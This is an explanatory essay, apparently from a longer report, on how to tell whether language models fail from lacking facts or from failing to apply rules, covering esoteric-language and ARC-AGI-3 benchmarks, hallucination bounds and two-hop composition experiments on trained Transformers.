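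The simplest reason a model has not seen a problem is that the problem was published after the model's training data cut-off. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) cites LiveCodeBench, which keeps adding new programming problems, as a test of this kind. It also cites a comparison in which some models' accuracy was up to 8 per cent lower on a newly written set of school mathematics problems than on a well-known one. Such tests protect well against memorised answers, provided that the developer's cut-off date also covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

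Tests published after a model's knowledge cut-off can show that it didn't memorise the questions, but they are much weaker evidence that the questions are far from what it has seen. The sum 4,817 + 2,936 is a familiar kind of problem even if it was first published this morning, and people who write new competition problems reuse old ideas. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after its knowledge cut-off. This is impressive, but the game is a sequel, and there is plenty of advice online about playing the original. shash42 considers even "live" tests useless unless the kind of problem keeps changing unpredictably. That goes too far, because a live test can still reveal that a model memorised the old questions, but he is right that a problem's publication date doesn't show how similar it is to earlier ones.

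### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

Sharma and Chopra use obscure programming languages to test models on tasks far from what the models have seen. Their EsoLang-Bench has 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels, to be solved in five "esoteric" languages that people invented mostly for fun. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning, and a program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. The model receives the language's documentation with each problem, and its program must pass all six hidden tests.

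The training data are secret, so as a stand-in for how much of each language the models have seen, the researchers use the number of projects labelled with that language on the code-sharing site GitHub. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the best score that any model reached with any of five ways of prompting.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score (per cent) |
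|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 got the highest score on the esoteric languages, 11.2 per cent, when it could run its program and correct it up to five times. It solved nine of 80 problems, all from the easiest level. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In earlier work that Sharma and Chopra cite, examples had raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent. This fits the graded view, because examples seem to help more when the new language is close to one the model has seen a lot of.

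Sharma and Chopra attribute the drop from 100 to 11 per cent to leaving the training distribution. But they also describe the languages as hard by design, and judging by the table, this difficulty matters a great deal. Among the five languages, the score hardly follows the number of projects. Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Brainfuck or Whitespace but a higher score than either, and models did better in Shakespeare, the rarest, than in Whitespace or Unlambda. The same algorithm can in principle be written in all of these languages, but it is harder to write in some than in others. A competent Python programmer with the Brainfuck manual would also find most of the harder problems very laborious.

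The types of error are more informative than the total. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100 per cent of GPT-5.4's first attempts did not run, often because they broke basic rules of the language that were in the prompt. Its Whitespace programs, for instance, frequently contained visible characters. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most programs were valid, and many ran to the end but gave the wrong output. The failures to run look like unfamiliarity with the language, but the wrong outputs could as easily be slips in a long, fiddly calculation.

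These scores are for models from early 2026 and before, whose only tool was feedback from running their program. A newer model that could also write and run helper programs might automatically translate from an easier language, and a high score would then show something different about the model.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to avoid both problems by using invented games that ordinary people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial what the controls do and what the goal is. They are meant to require only basic concepts that nearly everyone has, such as objects and counting. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with the number people need, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that the player solved 60 per cent of the games.

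In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and among other things it determines how much of the model's earlier work goes into the next prompt. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but there is a gap between the harnesses at every setting.

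| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The games were equally new to Astra under both harnesses, and its parameters were the same, so distance from the training data can't explain the gap. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the Standard score alone that Astra lost a third of the points because the games were unfamiliar.

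The Standard harness may have made the test less familiar to Astra. OpenAI had already reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and explained that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible. If Astra was trained similarly, a prompt without that reasoning is unlike most of what it saw in post-training, whatever the game. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but the size of the effect makes it plausible.

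Any claim about generalisation has to specify the system under test. "Astra" can mean a set of parameters that turns a prompt into probabilities, or those parameters together with software that manages their memory. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and according to The Decoder it gave the same reason when OpenAI published its own results. That is a good reason when comparing models, but the other harness is closer to normal use for someone who wants to know what the product can learn. ARC Prize now reports both. Scores from different harnesses can't be compared directly, as many news reports did when they set Astra's 99.9 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8, which is still a very large improvement.

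With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. The number of actions is a fair measure of experience within a game, but Chollet's formula also counts what the player had before starting, which for Astra includes all its training. That training may have included games of this type, since 25 of them are public and any developer can build more. The hidden test games would then be new to Astra but of a type its developers already knew, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the score is due to that.

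## Missing facts and unapplied rules: how to tell them apart

A model can fail a test because it lacks a fact, which has little to do with how unusual the test is. In the invented example, a model that answers "1986" to item C, "In what year was Gina's friend born?", makes a missing-fact failure, because the corpus omits Hugo's birth year. If a model can recall both facts behind item B, "In what year was Eva's friend born?", but still answers wrongly, it makes a rule-application failure, though an accuracy score counts both kinds of failure as errors.

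### Why a missing fact is no failure to generalise

A model can generalise to a new question only if its training data have some bearing on the answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use "arbitrary" for facts that no rule determines, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that no underlying rule dictates that *The Shining* came out in 1977. Systematic facts follow from rules, so anyone who has learned to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if no text has ever included that comparison.

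On this view, item C can't test generalisation, because nothing in the corpus indicates when Hugo was born. Whether an item can test generalisation depends on the reference data as well as on the fact being asked for. If the corpus also included the fact that Hugo and Finn were twins, Hugo's birth year could be inferred from Finn's, and a model that couldn't give it would have failed to draw that inference.

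Kalai and Vempala prove that a model can be expected to get arbitrary facts wrong even under ideal conditions. Their theorem concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In its simplest form, it gives a lower bound on the share of a model's output that consists of hallucinations:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

- n is the number of training documents, each of which states at most one fact.
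- M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n.
- Miscalibration measures how far the model is from producing statements about as often as they occur in real text.
- F/H is the number of true facts of the relevant kind divided by the number of similar but false statements.

The bound holds for at least 99 per cent of possible training sets. It assumes that the documents are independent draws from one distribution and contain no falsehoods, that the model writes without a prompt, and that the facts missing from the training data are, on average, equally likely to be true.

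M appears in the formula because it estimates how often the next document will state a new fact. If we remove one document from the training data, its fact is missing from the rest exactly when that fact appears only once. If this is true of half of the documents, about half of all further documents should state new facts too. A calibrated model therefore has to assign about half of its probability to new statements. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala suggest that half of all posts about people's lunches might state facts that appear nowhere else, in which case about half of what a calibrated model writes on the subject would be false.

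The bound is weaker than the paper's title suggests. For birthdays, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82. The formula therefore gives no guarantee unless more than 82 per cent of the facts appear only once. Developers can also reduce hallucinations by giving up some calibration, as *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) deliberately does by shifting probability towards facts that the model has learned well.

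The most important part of the theorem for OOD generalisation is its assumption that the new facts come from the same distribution as the training data. The model therefore makes these errors without any distribution shift. Kalai and Vempala treat an out-of-distribution prompt as a separate cause of hallucination. Their example is a request to complete "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", which may have no true completion.

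Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a more general bound that covers systematic facts too. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Suppose we use the model to sort texts into valid and invalid, by accepting a text whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. We test this on a mixture of texts, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random from E. If the sorting is wrong at rate c, then

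error rate of the model's own writing ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total that they have in the training distribution.

Because the test is half valid texts and half errors, 2c is the share of errors accepted plus the share of valid texts rejected. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the model's total probability for them. The share of valid texts rejected is at most δ more than the model's total probability for everything it rejects. Rejected valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to that total, and rejected errors contribute the rest. Adding these up proves the bound.

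If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model cannot tell the right date from the other 364. The rate c is then close to one half, and almost everything the model writes about such birthdays must be wrong. Counting letters, by contrast, follows a rule that a model can learn. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. A model that counted properly would bring c down to nearly zero without learning any new fact. The same inequality applies in both cases, but a better model can lower c only where there is a rule to learn. The argument for a parameter coverage ceiling is therefore more convincing for missing information than for arithmetic.

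A model that lacks a fact could still say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. "Admit it when you don't know" is a rule that applies even to people the model has never read about, and a model that invents a date has not followed it. So although the gap in the corpus explains why a model can't give Hugo's birth year, making one up is still a failure. A test of the second ability has to count "I don't know" as the right answer to item C. Kalai and colleagues found that most tests give no credit for that answer, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance.

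### Sorting the errors

To separate the two kinds of failure, researchers ask the model about each atomic fact on its own, for example "Who is Eva's friend?" and "In what year was Finn born?". They score the model's use of the rule only on two-hop questions for which it gets both facts right.

Suppose that a model answers 1,000 two-hop questions with the following results. The numbers are invented.

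| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| At least one fact missing | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The model is right 70 per cent of the time when it knows both facts, but its overall accuracy is 45 per cent. Of its 550 errors, 370 involve a missing fact and 180 are failures to apply the rule. Teaching the model more facts and teaching it to combine them would both raise the score. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy might think the model usually can't chain two facts, and couldn't tell which kind of teaching would help more.

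The 30 right answers in the second row must come from shortcuts, such as a lucky guess or an association between the first name in the question and the answer. Shortcuts presumably also work for some of the 600 questions in the first row. If they work at the same rate there, 7.5 per cent, the model successfully applies the rule to about 68 per cent of the 600 questions instead of 70.

A missing fact is enough to explain each of the 370 errors in the second row, but the model might have failed even with the fact. If it chains facts no better on these questions than on the others, supplying all the missing facts would still leave about 120 of the 400 wrong.

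In 2022, Press and colleagues used the term "compositionality gap" for failures in which a model knows two facts but doesn't combine them correctly. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopaedic knowledge. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, confirmed the gap in newer models and on more kinds of tasks, such as finding the birth year of a book's author, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

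The size of the gap depends on the denominator. Khandelwal and Pavlick define it as the proportion of examples in which the model gets both single steps right and the combination wrong. Taken literally, that is 180 out of 1,000, or 18 per cent. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) measures how often the two-hop answer is right when both single answers are. Here that is 70 per cent, which implies a gap of 30 per cent. As a share of all wrong answers, the same 180 failures come to 33 per cent. This share is a poor measure of how well a model applies the rule, because it also depends on how many facts the model lacks. If the model knew half as many facts but chained them just as well, the share would fall.

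### Measurements on pretrained models

The simplest and least precise measurement comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 questions, such as which city is the capital of Hamlet's country. The models knew 19 or 20 of the facts for each step but got only 11 or 12 of the combined questions right. A typical mistake was to answer "Denmark", the bridge entity. With only 20 questions, a score of 12 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 40 to 80 per cent, and rewording the questions raised one model's score from 12 to 14.

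In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, two-hop questions and put the facts needed in the prompt. Every question came with two documents, each holding one of the facts, sometimes in different languages. They discarded every question that the models could answer without both documents. They report in the abstract that the model answered both sub-questions correctly but the full question wrongly "in up to 18% of cases", where the cases are the two-hop questions it answered wrongly. The share was 18 per cent when everything was in Chinese, and between 5 and 11 per cent when the documents and question were in different languages.

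The low shares are less reassuring than they seem. In the all-English test, 14 per cent of the wrong answers were failures of this kind, so in the other 86 per cent the model also got at least one sub-question wrong, even though it had been given the relevant document. These errors fit neither category well, because the fact was available but the model failed to extract it.

Meng and colleagues also found the reverse. For Chinese questions with documents in other languages, the model had got the first sub-question wrong in 33 per cent of the cases where its two-hop answer was correct. It seems to have used the first document anyway. In English questions of this type, that document contributed at least as much to the answer as usual, and adding distracting documents on the same topic sharply reduced performance. Failing a question about a single fact is therefore weaker evidence that the model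 lacks the fact than the sorting procedure assumes. Some of the 30 "shortcuts" in the invented table could be genuine reasoning from facts that the model had but could not state when asked.

Another way to separate the causes is to supply the facts that might be missing and see how much the score improves. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,186 chemistry questions that take one to four steps. Eleven models averaged about 37 per cent without any documents and 69 per cent when the prompt contained exactly the passages needed. The paper also tests three of the models with the same passages and an instruction to reason step by step.

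| Model | No documents (per cent) | All the evidence (per cent) | All the evidence, step by step (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.29 | 56.32 | 78.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.52 | 68.13 | 81.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 39.80 | 73.27 | 83.22 |

GPT-4o gained 24 percentage points from the facts and another 22 from writing out the steps. The second gain can't come from new facts, since the passages were the same. With the evidence alone, GPT-4o's answers averaged ten tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps. So much of what looks like an inability to combine facts may be an inability to do so without writing anything down. Some of the remaining errors aren't failures to combine facts, since eight of the questions that all eleven models got wrong with the evidence took only one step.

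The same paper also reports that 87.3 per cent of wrong answers were "composition failures", a figure that is easy to misread. The figure comes from a different set-up, in which the models searched for documents over several rounds, and covers only questions that a model couldn't answer unaided. An error counted as a composition failure if the right answer appeared somewhere in the retrieved text, even if the search had missed the evidence for an earlier step. For cases where the search had found the evidence for every step, the figure is 58.6 per cent, which the paper describes as a rate "across all errors". Even this lower figure probably includes many cases in which the model chose the wrong chemical from a long list of passages, which is not quite the same as failing to apply a rule.

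Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, looked more closely at failures where no fact was missing. They took 82,021 two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those a model could answer by a shortcut. They then divided the questions for which a model could recall both facts into three groups. In the "correct" group, the model also answered the two-hop question correctly. In the "inconsistent" group, it failed, but used the same second fact successfully in another two-hop question. In the "incorrect" group, it failed and did not use that fact successfully in any two-hop question.

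For example, a model might know that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that the capital of Russia is Moscow, but fail to name the capital of the country he was a citizen of. If it can name the capital when the question starts from a different Russian, the case is inconsistent. Llama-3-8B had 1,005 correct, 1,032 inconsistent and 1,240 incorrect cases, and Qwen2.5-7B had 241, 252 and 275, so slightly under half of the failures in each set were inconsistent. Yao and colleagues selected these cases for analysis, so the counts don't show how often the models fail in general.

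They also looked for the bridge entity in the models' internal vectors at the last word of the question, where a model produces its answer. In Llama, they detected it there in 68 per cent of the correct cases, 60 per cent of the inconsistent ones and 18 per cent of the incorrect ones. The low rate in the incorrect cases suggests that the model usually works out the bridge entity too late or doesn't carry it forward. When they copied the internal vector from the end of the first step to the end of the question, the model often gave the right answer. This is good evidence that these were rule-application failures, because the copying added no new fact.

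Adding a fact doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Yao and colleagues tested methods of editing a model's parameters to change a single fact, such as a baseball player's citizenship. After edits with a method called ROME, Llama-3-8B correctly answered 87 per cent of the single steps in one test but only 18 per cent of the questions that combined them. Their own method, which also trains the model on small tasks that use the new fact, raised the score on the combined questions to 57 per cent.

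The failures follow a pattern. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, also kept only combined questions whose parts the model got right, and tried to predict which combinations would fail. They compared the internal vectors that a model computes for the two single questions. The more closely the vectors were aligned, the more often the model failed on the combined question. When they grouped the questions by alignment for Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was −0.855.

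### Facts known in only one form

The sorting procedure assumes that a model either has a fact or lacks it. The reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023, is a problem for this assumption. They found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that go from B to A. In the invented corpus, such a model could name Gina's friend but not say whose friend Hugo is.

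If we ask the second question on its own, the model fails, and the procedure records a missing fact. But the corpus contains the information, since "Gina's friend is Hugo" means that Hugo is the friend of Gina. It seems better to call this a failure to apply the rule that one can read a relation backwards. The result of the procedure therefore depends on which statements count as atomic.

Researchers should test each fact in the direction that the two-hop question uses. To answer "In what year was the person who has Hugo as a friend born?", a model must first get from Hugo to Gina. If it can't, its wrong answer is not evidence about chaining, so researchers should leave the question out of the chaining score and count the error separately as a failure to reverse. They also need to check that the reversed question has only one answer. For example, "Who has Ben as a friend?" has two answers,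 Ana and Carla.

Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Overall, the models drew inferences such as reversals and simple syllogisms more flexibly from information in the prompt. This suggests that a model can learn a fact and be able to apply a rule to text in its prompt, yet fail to apply that rule to the fact when it has to recall the fact from its parameters.

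The two failures are still distinct. If the model can state the fact when asked, it has still failed to apply what it knows. But a claim such as "the model can reverse relations" is incomplete unless the researcher specifies whether the facts were in the prompt or in the training data. A researcher who tests single facts with a document in the prompt, then asks the two-hop question without the document, hasn't shown that the model knew the facts it needed. Lampinen and colleagues also improved the results of fine-tuning by adding to the training data inferences that the model had drawn in context. This supports the diagnosis, because the original statements already implied those inferences.

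The same problem arises across languages. A model may know a fact in English and get it wrong in Russian. Lu and colleagues treat this as a failure to combine a known fact with a known language, but someone who tested the model only in Russian would conclude that it lacked the fact.

### Guesses and memorised answers

A model can answer a single-fact question correctly without having learned the fact. Suppose that a model lacks the second fact for each of 100 two-hop questions, and that each fact has four plausible answers. If it picks answers at random, it will get about 25 of the single-fact questions right, so the procedure will count those facts as learned. If it picks at random again on the 25 corresponding two-hop questions, it will get about 19 wrong, and those errors will look like failures to apply the rule.

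Researchers can ask each single question in several wordings and require every answer to be right. With three wordings, a model that guessed independently each time would pass on only one or two of the 100 facts. This doesn't help if the model makes the same guess every time, for instance by inferring someone's nationality from their surname. Facts with many possible answers, such as exact birthdays, are safer. Arbitrariness is also a matter of degree, since a surname carries some information about nationality but almost none about a birthday.

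A model may have memorised that 7 × 8 = 56, as many people have, even though the fact follows from a rule. A right answer then shows only that the model has the fact. The distinction between missing facts and unapplied rules still holds, because whether a fact follows from a rule doesn't depend on how a particular model arrives at it. But memorisation affects which arithmetic problems are worth testing. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for any corpus to list, so a model that reliably adds such numbers must be using some procedure.

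A model can also memorise the answer to a two-hop question. A web page that mentions "the author of *1984*, who was born in 1903" gives the answer in one step. To catch shortcuts, Yao and colleagues used a filter that leaves the first relation out of the question. If a model still answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of the Eiffel Tower, it may be relying on an association between the two names. They point out that the model may instead have inferred the missing relation, that the tower is in France. The filter can therefore also remove questions that the model answers by reasoning.

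### Rules that the model never learned

The 180 rule-application failures in the invented table could include cases where the model had no rule to apply. For example, the test might ask for someone's "grandfriend", meaning their friend's friend's friend. If the word never appears in the training data, even a model that has learned every friendship will fail. The sorting procedure would count this as a failure to apply a rule, but the model is missing a definition, which is an arbitrary fact like a birthday.

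The distinction can still be drawn even if rules are a kind of fact, because we can ask whether the reference data settle the rule, as we did for Hugo's birth year. If they don't, the rule counts as a missing fact. If the data contain a definition or thousands of worked examples, the model had what it needed and failed to generalise. Some cases will be unclear because the data contain only a few examples, which fit several rules equally well, as with addition and Kripke's "quus".

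Even when the data determine the rule, the procedure can't show whether the model never learned it or learned it and didn't use it on this occasion. In the inconsistent cases of Yao and colleagues, a model names the capital correctly when the question starts from one Russian but fails when it starts from another, so it can't be missing the rule altogether. If a model failed every two-hop question, there would be no such contrast. One could then put both facts in the prompt and ask again, but success would show only that the model can apply the rule to facts given in the prompt.

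Training a model from scratch on two-hop questions makes it easier to study how many examples the model needs before it learns a rule, because researchers can choose how many it sees.

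## Experiments on models that know the facts but must apply a rule

Researchers who train a model from scratch on invented data know every fact it has seen and every combination they withheld. If the model can state both facts behind a withheld two-hop question but can't combine them, a missing fact didn't cause the failure. If it answers correctly, it can't have memorised the answer.

### Long training and two different results

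In 2024, Wang, Yue and colleagues designed the experiment that others of this kind have followed. They invented 2,000 entities and linked each to others through 20 randomly chosen relations, which gave 40,000 atomic facts. They put 95 per cent of the facts in one group and 5 per cent in another. They then trained an eight-layer Transformer on all the facts, and on two-hop questions that each combined two facts from the larger group. The in-distribution test used new questions of the same sort, while the OOD test used questions that combined two facts from the smaller group.

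After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99 per cent of its training data right, but its accuracy on new in-distribution questions had not exceeded 9.2 per cent. After about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these questions approached 100 per cent, a late improvement that researchers call "grokking". Its accuracy on out-of-distribution questions stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

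Wang, Yue and colleagues explain grokking by how much a model has to store. In one experiment, there were 7.2 two-hop training questions for each fact in the larger group. A model that memorised everything would have to store 38,000 facts and 273,600 answers, while a model that chained facts would need at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, favours the more compact solution, and raising it made grokking happen sooner.

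The ratio of questions to facts mattered more than the amount of data. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Each fact leads on to only about 19 others in its group, so at this ratio the training data contained about 95 per cent of all possible questions, which makes the result less surprising.

In the second task, comparison, the model learned the value of an attribute such as age for each entity, and then had to say which of two entities was younger, or that they were the same age. In the invented corpus, an equivalent question is whether Finn, born in 1991, is younger than Dan, born in 1979. As before, the facts in the OOD test had appeared in training only as bare statements. This time the model generalised to them, but again only after long training. The same kind of model had failed with the first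 task's rule under the same definition of OOD, so Transformers can apply at least some rules, though not necessarily all, to facts they have met only in isolation.

The two tasks differ in whether the lookups have to happen in order. A model can look up two ages at the same time, but to answer "In what year was Eva's friend born?", it has to identify Eva's friend, Finn, before it can look up his birth year.

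### Four kinds of two-hop question

Both facts in that OOD composition test came from the smaller group, so it was unclear which of them caused the failure. To separate the possibilities, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) divided two-hop questions into four kinds in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, and Zhang and colleagues used the same division. Each kind is named with two letters, one for each fact in the order the question uses them. "I" stands for a fact from the group used to build the two-hop training questions, and "O" for a fact that appeared in training only as a bare statement.

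Illustrating all four requires two more facts in the invented corpus: Ivan's friend is Ben, and Jana's friend is Finn. No two-hop training question uses either fact.

| Kind | Example | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | In what year was Carla's friend born? | Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | 100 per cent |
| OI | In what year was Ivan's friend born? | Bare statement only | Used in two-hop training | Over 80 per cent |
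| IO | In what year was Eva's friend born? | Used in two-hop training | Bare statement only | Almost zero |
| OO | In what year was Jana's friend born? | Bare statement only | Bare statement only | Almost zero |

The accuracies come from Zhang and colleagues, whose data and eight-layer model closely followed those of Wang, Yue and colleagues. They trained the model for 3.5 million steps and tested it on 3,000 questions of each kind, except OO, which had 1,987. The model learned to answer II questions first and OI questions much later, but it never learned to answer the other two kinds.

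Success therefore depended on the second fact. The model could state every "O" fact when asked, and Finn's birth year on its own was as familiar to it as Ben's, so saying only that the model "fails out of distribution" might wrongly suggest that the inputs were strange.

To narrow down the cause further, Ye and colleagues took some facts from the larger group and used them only as the first step of training questions, never as the second. The model then failed on test questions that needed one of these facts as the second step, so practice using a fact as the first step had not enabled the model to use it as the second. Its performance on the other questions did not change.

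They are also sceptical about the success on OI questions, which they call "illusory". In their account, the model learns to represent Ben the same way whether it reaches him from Ana or from Ivan only because so many similar facts appear in two-hop training. The model learned to answer OI questions when the larger group contained 80 per cent of the facts, but not when it contained 50 or 30 per cent. These results show that the ability is fragile, but "illusory" seems too harsh, because treating Ben as the same person however the model reaches him is a large part of chaining facts.

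### Why the second fact matters

A Transformer passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position, using the vectors that the layer below produced at that position and earlier positions. Information can therefore move to higher layers and later positions, but it can't return to lower layers within a single prediction step.

In these experiments, a two-hop question consists of three tokens, such as "Eva", "friend" and "birth year". According to Zhang and colleagues, the model answers questions of this form in two stages:

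1. At the position of "friend", the first five layers look up Eva's friend and produce a vector that represents Finn.
2. At the position of "birth year", the last three layers combine this vector with the relation to find the year.

When the model trains on the bare fact, its input is "Finn" and "birth year", so the lower layers can retrieve 1991 immediately and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. This training therefore stores Finn's birth year in the lower layers but not in the upper ones. In the two-hop question, the vector for Finn is ready only after layer 5, and the remaining layers don't have his birth year stored. This problem doesn't arise for Ben, because training on two-hop questions stored his birth year in the upper layers too.

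Wang, Yue and colleagues had proposed that the upper layers store a copy of a fact only if the fact served as a second step during training. Zhang and colleagues tested this proposal in several ways.

The patching test replaced the vector for the bridge entity with the vector the model had computed for the same entity from a different fact. For example, it might insert the vector for Ben from "Carla's friend" into a question about Ana's friend, who is also Ben. If the model still answers correctly, the two vectors are interchangeable. The vectors were not interchangeable early in training. Vectors from "I" facts became interchangeable as accuracy on II questions rose, and vectors from "O" facts did so later, as accuracy on OI questions rose. Replacing the vector with noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using the original vector.

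The linearity test measured how much work the upper layers do. The researchers tried to predict the model's final vector by multiplying its layer 5 vector by a single fixed matrix. This worked almost perfectly for bare facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass on an answer that is already there. It worked much worse for two-hop questions, which still require a lookup in those layers.

A third test is more convincing, because the fit of a simple formula does not prove what the layers do. The researchers stopped layers 6 to 8 from reading the earlier position that held the entity. The model could still state most bare facts, but its accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero. Blocking the lower layers had the opposite effect.

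This explanation complicates the distinction between missing facts and unapplied rules. The model can state both facts in an IO question, so the usual way of sorting errors counts its wrong answer as a rule-application failure. But the model has learned the rule, since it applies it correctly to thousands of other questions. It fails here because the layers that apply the rule lack a copy of the fact. "Rule-application failure" is still the better name, because the training data contained everything needed for the answer. But it would be wrong to infer from the name that the model stores facts and rules separately and can apply the rule to any fact it stores.

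### Two remedies

If this explanation is right, teaching the upper layers the missing facts should fix the failure. Zhang and colleagues extracted the vectors that represent entities and relations at layer 5 and used them to train only the layers above, on the "O" facts. For example, they would train those layers to produce 1991 from the vectors for Finn and "birth year". Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, even though this training included neither.

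The result strongly supports the diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that the model can generalise, because the extra training gave the upper layers exactly the facts they lacked, in the form the test questions require. In the test, the model only had to connect this second step to the first.

The other remedy changes the architecture to a looped Transformer, which passes the input through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same parameters as the bottom four, so that whatever the lower layers learn about Finn is also available in the upper layers. They tested this with two types of model, on the invented symbols and on sentences built from Wikidata about real people. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

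| Looped model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, invented symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, sentences from Wikidata | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, sentences from Wikidata | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

This is the more impressive of the two, because the "O" facts received no additional training. The exact figures are less certain, since an appendix to the same paper puts the looped model at about 80 per cent on OI questions and 60 per cent on OO. Size also mattered, as a looped model with only four layers reached about 10 per cent on OO questions. In 2024, Wang, Yue and colleagues had also found that sharing layers in this way made OOD composition possible, although the model learned it much more slowly than in-distribution composition.

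The standard model has a different architecture and got a different result from the same facts and training questions, so the data alone did not cause the failure.

### One hundred thousand invented people

Most of these experiments use strings of arbitrary symbols, but *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* uses ordinary English. Its corpus contains short biographies of 100,000 invented people, with six details about each person, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. Every biography appears in five wordings because earlier research found that models need such variety to reliably answer questions about single facts.

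The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group. The pretraining text included biographies of everyone, but it included material that combines two facts only for the exposed group. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the held-out group. The model had to answer immediately.

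They tried nine ways of writing the additional material. An important choice was whether to name the friend ("Ana's friend Ben was born in 1984") or not ("Ana's friend was born in 1984"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a Llama-style model for some of the formats.

| Additional pretraining material | Exposed, one fact | Exposed, two-hop | Held-out, one fact | Held-out, two-hop |
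|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2 | 95 | 2 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 97 | 2 | 92 | 2 |
| Sentences that leave the name out | 95 | 69 | 91 | 2 |
| Structured records that leave the name out | 98 | 77 | 99 | 1 |
| All four kinds of sentence and record together | 99 | 78 | 87 | 1 |

The fourth row is the clearest example. The model correctly answered 77 per cent of two-hop questions about exposed people, but only 1 per cent of those about held-out people. Missing facts can't explain this failure, because the model correctly answered 99 per cent of single-hop questions about the held-out people.

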